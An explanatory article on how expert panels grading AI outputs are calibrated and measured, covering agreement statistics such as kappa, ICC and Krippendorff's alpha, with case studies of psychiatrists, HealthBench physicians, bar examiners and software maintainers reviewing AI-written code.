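# Calibrating panels of expert judges who grade AI outputs against implicit standards

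## What does an expert panel do when it grades AI outputs?

Expert grading is a way to assess AI systems on work that has no answer key. Specialists such as physicians, lawyers or programmers read a model's output and score it. Developers and researchers then combine the scores to judge the model, or use them to train another one. Most of the vocabulary and statistics come from educational testing and clinical research, where people were scoring essays, interviews and patient encounters long before AI outputs needed grading.

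A woman writes to a chatbot in the evening that her chest has felt tight since the afternoon, and asks whether she can wait until morning to see someone. The chatbot replies that anxiety often causes such tightness, suggests a breathing exercise, and adds at the end that she should seek urgent care if the pain spreads. A physician reads the exchange and scores the reply, called the *output*, from 1 to 5 for safety. The physician is a *judge*, a human expert who grades outputs. A model that does the same job is an *automated judge*. If three physicians score the reply and someone averages their scores, the three are a *panel*.

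The physician usually works from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria or level descriptions. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, gave three psychiatrists eight five-point scales, with a description for every point, to rate qualities such as the severity of potential harm, empathy, and clarity about the chatbot's limits. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, physicians write criteria for each question, each worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for misleading content. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which applied these rubrics to Google's AI-written search summaries, reports a median of 12 criteria per question. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations about adolescent mental health, clinicians first decided whether each criterion applied, then marked it as met, partly met or missed.

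No matter how long a rubric is, it leaves some of the decision to the judge. For example, the criterion "gives appropriate advice about urgency" does not specify whether a reply to a woman with a tight chest should open with a warning or can leave it to the last sentence. The physician decides that using an *implicit standard*, one that experts apply but have not fully put into words. Jafari and colleagues found a clear example when they interviewed their psychiatrists about the scale for boundaries and disclaimers. Working from the same written descriptions, one psychiatrist gave a high grade only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, while another was satisfied if the reply did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help.

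*Calibration* means getting judges to apply the same standard and checking that they do. (Forecasters use the word differently, for the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.) The psychiatrists calibrated in a 90-minute session, where they went through the scales, graded practice examples and discussed where they differed. Each then graded 360 responses alone, and they still differed over disclaimers.

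### Verdicts and training data

A panel's scores are mainly used to evaluate a model and to train it, and a developer may want the same experts to help with both. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. In a safety evaluation, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations and found 39 to 52% fewer undesired responses from a new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. Clinicians also wrote ideal responses. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour, which it calls taxonomies, and uses them to teach the model as well as to measure it.

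To train a model on human judgments, developers usually start by building a *reward model*. People score outputs or say which of two they prefer, the reward model learns to predict those judgments, and developers use its scores to train another model. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains on the judgments themselves, and safety classifiers such as Llama Guard learn directly from outputs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Jafari and colleagues note that about 1,000 well-chosen examples can be enough to adapt a model to a specialised task. With so few examples, the habits of two or three experts can strongly influence the finished system.

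Differences in strictness between judges cause different problems in evaluation and in reward model training. Suppose an evaluation passes any model whose average safety score reaches 4. A strict panel may fail a model that a lenient panel would pass, even if both panels would rank every output in the same order. This doesn't affect a reward model that learns only which of two outputs a given judge preferred, because a judge who scores everything a point lower still prefers the same output. But if a strict judge scored one output and a lenient judge scored the other, the scores may imply a preference that neither judge holds, and the reward model will learn it.

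Panels are needed for work that software can't grade. Software can run code against a test suite, verify a formal proof, or compare a number with an answer key. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, lists creative writing, safety and open-ended reasoning as tasks beyond automatic scoring, where people or automated judges have to assess quality. Judging the reply about the tight chest is another such task. Jafari and colleagues explain that grading is even harder in mental health, because no biological test settles whether a reply was good, and the judge never sees its consequences, which unfold over months or years.

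Automated judges do much of the grading, but experts still have a role. *Does the Citation Matter?* used GPT-4.1 to produce grades on 41,180 criteria, because there were far too many to grade by hand and its own coders had no clinical training. Physicians had written every criterion, and the evidence for trusting GPT-4.1's grades was a comparison with physicians' grades on a sample of 3,000 examples.

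### Severity, pattern disagreement and inconsistency

Suppose one physician gives the reply a 4 and a colleague gives it a 2. The colleague may have higher *severity*, a general tendency to score strictly, and give most replies about two points less than other physicians would. Or the colleague may be no stricter than others overall, but give low scores to any reply that mentions anxiety before ruling out a heart problem. This is *pattern disagreement*, which is disagreement about particular outputs that remains after adjusting for differences in severity. Or the colleague may have graded the reply at the end of a long shift, and would have given it a 4 the next morning.

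Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write the standard statistical model of a score in a form that keeps these apart. The score that judge *j* gives to output *i* is a sum:

x_ij = μ + r_i + c_j + rc_ij + e_ij

Here μ is the overall average, r_i is how far the output lies above or below it, and c_j is the judge's severity, a constant that shifts every score from that judge. The interaction between this judge and this output, or pattern disagreement, is rc_ij, and e_ij is leftover error, including the effect of the day. If each judge grades each output only once, the last two terms can't be separated. To separate them, the organisers must have the same judge grade some outputs again, mixed in with the others.

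Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein make the same division but call the two parts level noise and pattern noise. The squares of the two add up to the square of the total noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise* applies their scheme to cancer radiotherapy. An oncologist who always outlines a larger treatment area than a colleague contributes level noise, while two who differ only over certain kinds of tumour contribute pattern noise. Occasion noise, the effect of things like fatigue or time pressure, is part of pattern noise in this scheme.

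The largest component of disagreement varies from panel to panel. Severity stood out in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), where one of four judges averaged 2.47 on one scale while the others averaged between 2.09 and 2.21. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, an analysis of 134,000 reviews of grant applications, the disagreement came mostly from how particular reviewers responded to particular applications, so correcting for strict and lenient reviewers would have left most of it in place.

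### Four measures of agreement

*Inter-rater reliability* is how consistently the judges on a panel give the same outputs the same scores. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of the outputs graded by two judges that both scored the same. On scales with many points, researchers often also report agreement within one point, which can be much higher. Two clinicians in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of AI tools for emergency triage, gave the same score on a six-point scale 48.7% of the time and came within one point of each other 88.8% of the time.

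Percent agreement takes no account of luck. Two judges who each pass 90% of outputs, choosing at random, will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement to expect from chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed proportion of agreement. P_e is the proportion expected if each judge kept their own mix of scores but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. The correction can be large. OpenAI found that its clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. At 74% agreement, kappa would be 0.48 if each clinician called half the responses desirable, but 0.19 if each called 80% of them desirable.

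Basic kappa suits two judges and unordered categories. Fleiss' kappa handles larger panels, and weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements on an ordered scale less than large ones. All three can be misleadingly low when nearly every verdict is the same, because expected agreement is then so high that a few disagreements sharply reduce the score. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians judged the realism of simulated patients and mostly preferred the same simulator. Fleiss' kappa was −0.06 despite substantial raw agreement.

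For numerical scores the usual choice is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in the scores that comes from differences between the outputs:

ICC = σ²_outputs / (σ²_outputs + σ²_judges + σ²_residual)

The middle term in the denominator is the variance due to severity, and the last combines pattern disagreement with error. With that middle term included, the coefficient measures absolute agreement, and its common form for a single judge is ICC(2,1). Without it, the result is a consistency ICC, which fits cases where only the order of the outputs and the distances between them matter. To estimate ICC(2,1) from *n* outputs and *k* judges, statisticians use mean squares:

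ICC(2,1) = (MSO − MSE) / (MSO + (k − 1)·MSE + (k/n)·(MSJ − MSE))

MSO is *k* times the variance of the outputs' average scores, MSJ is *n* times the variance of the judges' averages, and MSE is the mean square of what remains after both effects are removed. A related figure, ICC(2,k), describes the average of the whole panel. It is higher because averaging cancels some of the differences between judges, so a reader needs to know which of the two a paper is quoting. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), four counselling experts rated the same 24 sessions, and the ICC was 0.53 for one expert and 0.82 for the mean of four.

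Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

In the version for interval scales, D_o is the average squared difference between two judges' scores for the same output. D_e is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole collection, regardless of judge or output. Alpha is 1 when the judges agree perfectly and 0 when their scores for the same output differ as much as scores drawn at random from the collection. It works with any number of judges and with missing scores, and researchers can also use it for categories or ranks by changing how it measures differences.

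### Two judges, four outputs

These measures can give very different results. In a small example, judges A and C score the same four chatbot replies from 1 to 5.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Judge C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.25 |

C's scores are always two points below A's. Both think the third output is the best and the other three are equally good, so the correlation between their scores is 1. They never give the same score, so exact agreement is 0.

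The outputs' average scores are 3, 3, 4 and 3, which have a variance of 0.25. Multiplying by the number of judges, 2, gives MSO = 0.5. The judges' average scores have a variance of 2, and multiplying by the number of outputs, 4, gives MSJ = 8. Output and severity account for all the variation in the scores, so MSE = 0. Then ICC(2,1) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0 + (2/4) × 8) = 0.5 / 4.5, or about 0.11. The consistency ICC, which leaves out severity, is 1.

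Each output's scores differ by 2, so D_o for alpha is 4. The eight scores form 28 pairs, whose squared differences sum to 76, so D_e is 76/28, or about 2.71. Alpha is 1 − 4/2.71, or about −0.47.

These two judges agree on how each output compares with the rest, although a value so far below zero can suggest opposed views. The value is low because of the pool used to calculate D_e. Of its 28 pairs, 12 join two scores from the same judge, and these are nearly identical because each judge uses a narrow part of the scale. Those pairs lower the expected disagreement, while the observed disagreement always compares A with C and so includes the full gap between them. Weighted kappa with squared differences takes its chance level only from pairs of one A score and one C score, and on the same data it is about +0.09.

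Judges who rank outputs in opposite orders can produce a negative alpha too. If one gives 1, 2, 4, 5 and the other 5, 4, 2, 1, alpha is −0.75, even though they are equally severe. You can tell the two cases apart by looking at the correlation, which is now −1, or at the scores themselves. Alpha also depends on which outputs are in the sample. If A gives 3, 3, 5, 5 and C gives 1, 1, 3, 3, the gap is still two points on every output, but the outputs differ more from each other, so alpha rises to 0.125 and ICC(2,1) to 0.40.

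The example simplifies real data. On the boundaries scale, Jafari and colleagues obtained an alpha of −0.203 and took it to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. Their counts look more like the table above. Judge A averaged 3.82 and judge C 2.13. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4, so C was hardly ranking the responses at all, let alone in reverse order. The interviews do show that the two held different standards for a disclaimer, but that evidence doesn't depend on the sign of alpha.

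Alpha can be negative even when judges agree closely. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, it fell below zero for the four chatbots on which the judges agreed most. The behaviour of these chatbots hardly changed from day to day, so a few stray scores determined alpha.

### Thresholds and where they come from

Researchers usually describe an agreement score with a word. The most common scale for kappa is Landis and Koch's from 1977, which labels 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* shows this scale beside a 1991 adaptation by Altman that replaces "substantial" with "good", and notes that what counts as good agreement depends on the use. Researchers use different scales for the ICC. Jafari and colleagues follow one on which "fair" starts at 0.40 and "excellent" at 0.75. *Scoring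 reading parameters*, a study of eyesight charts, follows another, on which anything under 0.5 is poor and anything above 0.9 is excellent. A panel's ICC of 0.45 would therefore be fair on the first scale and poor on the second.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that the Landis–Koch scale has no special authority in AI evaluation and proposes minimum alphas that rise with the stakes: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 where a score is used to decide on deployment. These thresholds are also conventions, though tying them to the consequences is sensible. Of 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents in Caban's survey, 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic, so readers have nothing to compare with any threshold. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, would drop thresholds altogether and use low agreement to find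 where judges interpret a criterion differently.

Scores can also be wrong when the agreement coefficient is high. Three physicians who had all learned the same outdated rule about chest pain would agree perfectly and all be wrong. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) warn in *Beyond Agreement* that graders of educational data who share a bias can reach impressive agreement on superficial judgments.

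The best-known reliability threshold, 0.8, comes from a remark Krippendorff made in 1980 about content analysis, according to Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008). He had observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant if reliability was below 0.8. Training a model is a different use of the data, so Reidsma and Carletta simulated it. They generated 3,000 examples with known correct labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human coders at every level of kappa from 0 to 1, trained a neural network on 2,000 examples and tested it on the rest. When the coders' errors were random, the network learned the correct pattern despite them, and its accuracy was higher on the true labels than on the corrupted ones. When the coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and because the test labels had the same flaw,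 its measured accuracy was too high. If the underlying relationship was weak, this could happen even at a kappa above 0.8.

A reward model may therefore learn more safely from a panel with a lot of random scatter than from one with a better agreement coefficient and a consistent quirk. As a partial check, Reidsma and Carletta suggest testing whether two coders' labels are still associated on only the items where they disagreed. If they are, the disagreement has a pattern that a model can learn. If they are not, there may still be a pattern, particularly when few items have labels from both coders.

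## How much do experts disagree about AI outputs?

Agreement among experts varies widely across grading tasks. In studies from 2026, the ICC for a single expert ranges from below 0.1 to above 0.9. Two medical data sets are detailed enough to trace where the disagreement comes from. Three psychiatrists graded every output in one, while 186 physicians shared the work in the other, where most outputs had only two judges.

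### Three psychiatrists, 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues wrote prompts from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis, addiction and ADHD. They varied how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. For example, one heavy drinker hints at an after-work routine, while another admits to drinking far more than before. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts. After their 90-minute calibration session, the psychiatrists graded all 360 replies on all eight scales without knowing which model wrote each one.

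| Scale (5 is best) | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | ICC, one judge | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
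| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |

No scale came near an ICC of 0.40, the threshold for fair reliability in the guideline that Jafari and colleagues follow. The largest gap between two judges' average scores was 1.69 points, on boundaries, followed by 1.24 on empathy. Across all scales, judge A scored a reply higher than judge C did in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%.

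Jafari and colleagues measured how far the three scores for each reply lay, on average, from their mean. The average distance was 0.598 points for replies about suicide, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. They report that disagreement was highest on suicide and self-harm, although the figure for replies to users with hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602. The gap of 0.14 points between suicide and ADHD is small on a five-point scale, and its confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.26. But suicide and self-harm made up a fifth of all replies and seven of the ten on which the judges disagreed most.

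In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different priority. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and tended to pass those that couldn't. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and regarded a safe but cold reply as a failure if it made the person close the chat. C worried that a chatbot has no information about a user's culture, isolation or access to care, and wanted it to state its limits. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the scores differ because the judges hold coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that no amount of calibration would remove the difference.

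### Does the pattern of scores support that explanation?

The negative alpha on boundaries, which is part of their case, reflects a difference in severity and not opposite rankings. Judge C gave a 2 to 92% of replies, almost regardless of judge A's score. The ICC confirms this. Its numerator, MSO − MSE, is the number of judges times the average covariance between pairs of judges, so the ICC would also be negative if high scores from one judge usually went with low scores from the others. It was 0.087 (confidence interval 0.051 to 0.123), so on average the judges' scores tended weakly to rise and fall together.

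The written scale probably contributed to the difference in severity. Level 2 reads "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while level 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation to seek professional care where needed. Many replies may have fit neither level, because they recommended a professional and made no diagnosis but didn't mention that the chatbot was an AI. C went by the missing disclaimer and A by the referral, so each was applying part of the scale.

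The harm scales raise a bigger problem for the idea that C applied one demanding philosophy throughout. On both scales 5 means no harm, so C's high scores mean that C saw the least harm of the three, although Jafari and colleagues interpret them as a perception of greater harm. C could have used the scales upside down, but then C would have considered the typical reply close to lethal. C probably thought the replies were harmless but not very good. C averaged 0.87 points below A on the six quality scales and 0.43 points above A on the two harm scales, so a single adjustment for C's overall severity would move C's harm scores further from A's.

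### 186 physicians, 60,896 judgments

Physicians also graded responses in HealthBench, the OpenAI benchmark, on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, marking each as met or not met. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each a combination of a conversation, a response and a criterion. Exactly two physicians judged 94% of the cases, and the judges disagreed on 22.5% of all cases. The raw agreement is close to the 71 to 77% that OpenAI found among its mental health clinicians.

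Correcting for chance makes the agreement look much weaker. Physicians marked criteria as met in 77% of their judgments. Two physicians who did so at random would agree 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, of the time. Averaged over pairs of judges, the actual agreement was about 78%, which gives

κ ≈ (0.78 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.37

This estimate is approximate, since it assumes that all physicians have the same pass rate and ignores differences between criteria.

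Borgohain and Mariathas then split the variance of the grades. Physicians' individual severity accounted for 2.4%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in their pass rates. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%, and everything else for 81.8%. When they removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points.

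They treat the remaining 81.8% as pattern noise and occasion noise, the parts of disagreement that are specific to a judge and a case. However, their model has terms only for the physician and the criterion, not the case. Suppose one response clearly meets a criterion, another clearly doesn't, and two physicians grade both responses correctly. The difference between the responses still counts towards the 81.8%, even though the physicians agreed.

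The 82% residual can be roughly corrected using the rate at which pairs of judges disagree. For yes/no grades, the variance within a case is half that rate, so 0.22 / 2 = 0.11. That is about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for severity leaves about 58% for pattern disagreement and inconsistency. The other 23 points or so of the residual are differences between responses that physicians recognised in common. Disagreement over particular cases is still the largest component, but well below 82%.

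The same arithmetic gives a reliability of about 0.28 for one physician applying one criterion, setting aside differences between criteria. The psychiatrists' eight ICCs average 0.21, so by this rough comparison a single judge's score was similarly informative about an output in both groups, although the sources of disagreement differed.

Physicians agreed most about clearly good responses and split over borderline ones. They disagreed on 38.5% of cases where fewer than half of the judgments were favourable, but on only 1.9% where more than 94% were. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because physicians who all pass a response can't disagree about it. When Borgohain and Mariathas excluded each case from the calculation of its own quality, a smaller effect remained, which explained about 3% of the variation.

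They found an effect of similar size for missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. *Reducible* uncertainty comes from missing context or ambiguous wording, and *irreducible* uncertainty comes from open questions in medicine. Judges disagreed on 28.0% of cases with reducible uncertainty and 13.2% of cases with none, an odds ratio of 2.55. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases with only irreducible uncertainty, an odds ratio of 1.01.

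Open medical questions caused no extra disagreement. The physicians were grading how a response handled uncertainty, and they could agree that it should say the evidence is unsettled. Disagreement was lowest on the criteria about hedging (19.2%) and highest on those about asking for missing context (30.0%). Conversations with gaps probably come up more often under the context criteria, so the odds ratio of 2.55 may partly reflect those criteria rather than the gaps themselves. In any case, the labels explain only 3.4% of the variation.

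Physicians' disagreement also complicates the evaluation of automated judges. *Does the Citation Matter?* compared GPT-4.1's grades with physicians' using macro-F1, a score that weights "met" and "not met" equally. GPT-4.1 matched physicians slightly better (0.707) than physicians matched each other (0.681).

### Why severity mattered so much more in one study

On a five-point scale, judges can differ a lot in how strictly they grade. One can give mostly 4s and another mostly 2s across a thousand responses. With yes/no grades, a slightly stricter judge changes the result only for responses near the cutoff between yes and no.

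HealthBench's criteria were also narrower. Most concern one kind of behaviour, such as referring an emergency, while the psychiatrists' scale for boundaries combined disclaimers, diagnosis and referral. Judges have to decide how to weigh the parts of a broad criterion, and a judge who weighs them differently will do so on every output. Yes/no grades can have the same problem. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in HealthBench conversations and asked clinicians whether the models dealt appropriately with the gap. A response could pass by admitting uncertainty, qualifying its advice or asking a question. One independent clinician passed 52% of 50 responses, and another passed 70% of the same responses. Some of the deletions had removed nothing that mattered, but the two clinicians still differed on the 28 responses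 where important clinical information was missing, passing 46% and 68%.

The number of judges also matters. Judge C supplied a third of all the psychiatrists' scores and took part in two of the three pairwise comparisons. An average HealthBench physician supplied about 0.5% of the judgments, so even a very strict one would barely affect the total. Three judges are also too few to show whether psychiatrists in general vary as much in severity as these did, since another three might all have shared Judge A's view of disclaimers.

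### Where experts agree more

Physicians agree more about whether an answer is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), they graded answers from five language models as correct or incorrect, with an average kappa of 0.61 and raw agreement of 84%. Raw agreement was only six points higher than in HealthBench, but kappa, which corrects for chance, was much higher because the grades were split more evenly between correct and incorrect.

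Agreement can be high on safety questions too. For *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing whether language models have dangerous capabilities, three specialists in chemical and biological safety scored two sets of 50 outputs. The ICC for a single expert was 0.91 on the first set and 0.85 on the second, even though one of the three was consistently stricter and scored in steps of five. The outputs may have ranged so widely, from harmless to dangerous, that this difference in strictness hardly affected the ICC. Agreement on the verdicts derived from the scores was lower, with kappas of 0.71 and 0.68.

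The closest contrast to the psychiatrists comes from suicide prevention. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians grade 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, with three grading each conversation. Alpha was 0.77. The clinicians had trained together and all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the benchmark. They used a form with 30 specific items, which determined the grades on five broader dimensions. Any of these differences could explain why they agreed so much better than the psychiatrists, and the study wasn't designed to separate their effects.

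Even so, the clinicians failed to reach a unanimous grade about a quarter of the time. The most common disagreement, making up 27.5% of the total, was between the top grade, "Best Practice", and the bottom grade, "High Potential for Harm". Alpha can be high for the whole set even when experts hold opposite views on a few conversations.

### Error, ambiguity and conflict of values

Physicians may score the reply to the woman with the tight chest differently for three reasons. One may give it a low score after overlooking the advice about urgent care in the last sentence. This is an *error*, which the physician would correct on a second reading. Two physicians may also differ because the woman hasn't given her age, and one pictures a student while the other pictures a retired smoker. This is *ambiguity*, and they would agree if they knew more about her or if the rubric specified which patient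 to assume. Finally, two physicians who read the reply carefully and picture the same patient may still differ, because one thinks a chatbot should send almost everyone with chest symptoms to hospital and the other worries about needless alarm. This is a *conflict of values*, which more information won't settle.

Judges may disagree because of error, because they have different facts or read the criterion differently, or because they hold different values. These causes can produce identical scores, so the organisers of a panel need other evidence to tell them apart. To estimate error, they can have judges regrade some outputs after a few weeks without seeing their earlier scores. They can also supply the missing facts or clarify the criterion, and see whether the judges converge. If a disagreement remains after both steps and the judges can explain each other's positions, it is probably about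 values.

Neither of the two main studies had anyone grade the same output twice, so they didn't measure how often graders would disagree with their own earlier grades. That inconsistency could be substantial. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reviewed the same breast biopsies twice. For a borderline diagnosis called atypia, they repeated their earlier verdict only 53% of the time. If physicians grading chatbots are similarly inconsistent, much of their apparent disagreement with one another comes from each physician's own inconsistency.

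Ambiguous grading rules can lead experts to disagree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three Thai bar examiners grade the same 15 essay answers from 0 to 10 under the official grading regulation. Alpha was 0.75 on the ten answers to two of the questions, but −0.34 on the five answers to the third. On that question, some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case, and the regulation doesn't specify how to grade such answers. One examiner gave them 1 or 2, while the other two gave them 6 to 8. With so few answers, the exact alphas mean little, but the examiners clearly disagreed where the regulation gave no guidance.

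One more sentence could fill the gap, and the examiners would probably then give similar scores. But whoever writes it has to decide how much a missing citation matters, and an examiner who disagrees will be following a rule they think is wrong. The rubric that Bentley and colleagues used includes such a rule for the question that divided the psychiatrists. It classes a chatbot's failure to disclose that it is an AI as suboptimal, with low potential for harm. A clinician with C's views and one with A's can both apply that rule and give the same grade, so we can't tell from their agreement whether either of them accepts it.

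It isn't clear how much of the psychiatrists' disagreement is irreducible. The interviews are good evidence of a conflict of values over disclaimers, but the written scale was also ambiguous about replies with a referral and no disclaimer. Nobody tried rewriting the scale to see how much of the 1.69-point gap would disappear. Jafari and colleagues object that longer calibration could produce group conformity in place of independent judgment. Pressing judges to agree does carry that risk, but clarifying the scale carries much less of it.

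### More judges, and what their average means

The usual remedy for unreliable scores is to average over more judges. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much this helps. If ρ₁ is the reliability of one judge, the reliability of the average of *k* judges is

ρ_k = k·ρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ₁)

When Jafari and colleagues pooled all eight scales, the ICC for one psychiatrist was 0.269. For three, the formula gives 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525, which is also the figure they report for the panel's average. Solving for *k* shows how many judges a target requires:

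k = ρ_k·(1 − ρ₁) / (ρ₁·(1 − ρ_k))

With the pooled ICC of 0.269, a panel would need about eleven psychiatrists to reach a reliability of 0.80 (0.80 × 0.731 / (0.269 × 0.20) = 10.9). That estimate is optimistic for most purposes, since the pooled ICC is higher than six of the eight ICCs for individual scales. It is probably higher because pooling counts differences between scales as differences between outputs. For example, all three judges gave higher scores for harm than for boundaries, which looks like agreement once the scales are pooled. A panel would need 18 psychiatrists to reach 0.80 on severity of harm and 42 on boundaries.

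The formula assumes that the extra judges come from the same population as the first ones and that their deviations are independent. Averaging then works well against individual errors, because two judges are unlikely to make the same mistake. It doesn't help when all the judges share a misunderstanding, such as one caused by a misleading line in the rubric.

If judges differ in their values, a larger panel still makes the average more stable, but it's less clear what the average describes. The psychiatrists' mean score on boundaries was 3.16, closest to level 3, which describes a reply that has a partial disclaimer but is still somewhat too directive. Neither A nor C would necessarily describe the typical reply that way, since A considered it an appropriate referral and C thought it lacked a disclaimer.

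The average also depends on who is on the panel. Suppose a reply refers the user to a professional but has no disclaimer, and every psychiatrist would give it either a 4, by A's standard, or a 2, by C's. If 80% of the psychiatrists on a large panel share A's standard, the average will be close to 3.6. If half do, it will be close to 3.0. With a pass mark of 3.5, the first panel passes the reply and the second fails it because the mix of standards differs. Adding a hundred psychiatrists to each panel from its original source would make its average more precise but would not remove the difference.

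An average can still be useful for comparing models if the judges' different standards favour the same one. Developers can check this by comparing the models separately for each judge. If A and C both prefer the new model to the old one, their dispute about disclaimers doesn't affect the choice. If they prefer different models, which model has the higher average depends only on how many judges on the panel hold each standard and how far apart each judge scored the two models.

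## Can an implicit standard be written down?

The scale that divided the psychiatrists had no level for a reply that refers the user to a professional without mentioning that it comes from an AI. Adding one sentence to the scale would close that gap. But experts may not be able to close every such gap in advance, because they may never have put much of what they know about quality into words.

### Recognising quality without stated criteria

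Royce Sadler, a researcher on educational assessment, argued in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems* (1989) that experienced teachers can grade student work dependably while most of their idea of good work stays unspoken. He called this *guild knowledge*. As in a craft guild, newcomers learn it mainly by judging examples alongside people who already have it. Lists of criteria stay incomplete, he explained, because a teacher attends to only a few *manifest* criteria at any moment and considers the many *latent* ones only when something unusual in the work brings one to mind. For example, a physician grading replies about chest pain may not think to list "doesn't tell the patient to drive herself to hospital" until a chatbot gives that advice.

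The psychologist Teresa Amabile built a measurement method on this ability. In *Social psychology of creativity: A consensual assessment technique* (1982), she defined a product as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. In the Consensual Assessment Technique, people who know the field judge a set of works, such as children's collages. They get no criteria or joint training, and they don't discuss the works. Each judge sees the works in a different random order and rates them relative to one another. The judges also rate qualities such as technical skill, so the researcher can check whether the creativity ratings measure something distinct from those qualities.

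Experts can agree quite well without a scoring guide. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without one. The reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, and the reliability of all 17 professors' average grades was 0.96. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the second figure from the first: 17 × 0.58 / (1 + 16 × 0.58) = 0.96.

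Judges who agree without a rubric or a discussion must be responding to something they all notice in the work, but their agreement doesn't show what it is. Nagl cites research in which law grades rose with the length of the answer, the legibility of the handwriting and the amount of legal jargon, so professors could agree because they all favour long answers. Amabile's judges also compare works only within a set, so they could agree perfectly on the order without agreeing on which works are good enough.

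### Would maintainers merge the same code twice?

Maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes enter an open-source project, routinely apply an implicit standard. A change has to work, but also suit the project's style and be easy to maintain. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a comparison of this standard with an automated one. METR took AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues in which a change counts as solving an issue if it passes a set of tests. Four active maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them to check whether the tests rejected good code. The maintainers either accepted each change or requested revisions,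 without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had in fact merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, though on average they rated the human changes about 90% of the way to being mergeable. Conditions had changed since the original reviews, as the issues were old and the maintainers no longer had the projects' automated checks to help them. The two scikit-learn maintainers reviewed different changes, so the study can't show how often two current maintainers would disagree about the same one.

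To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, and the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. Some of the rejected changes had bugs or broke other code in ways the tests missed. Others worked but were too verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

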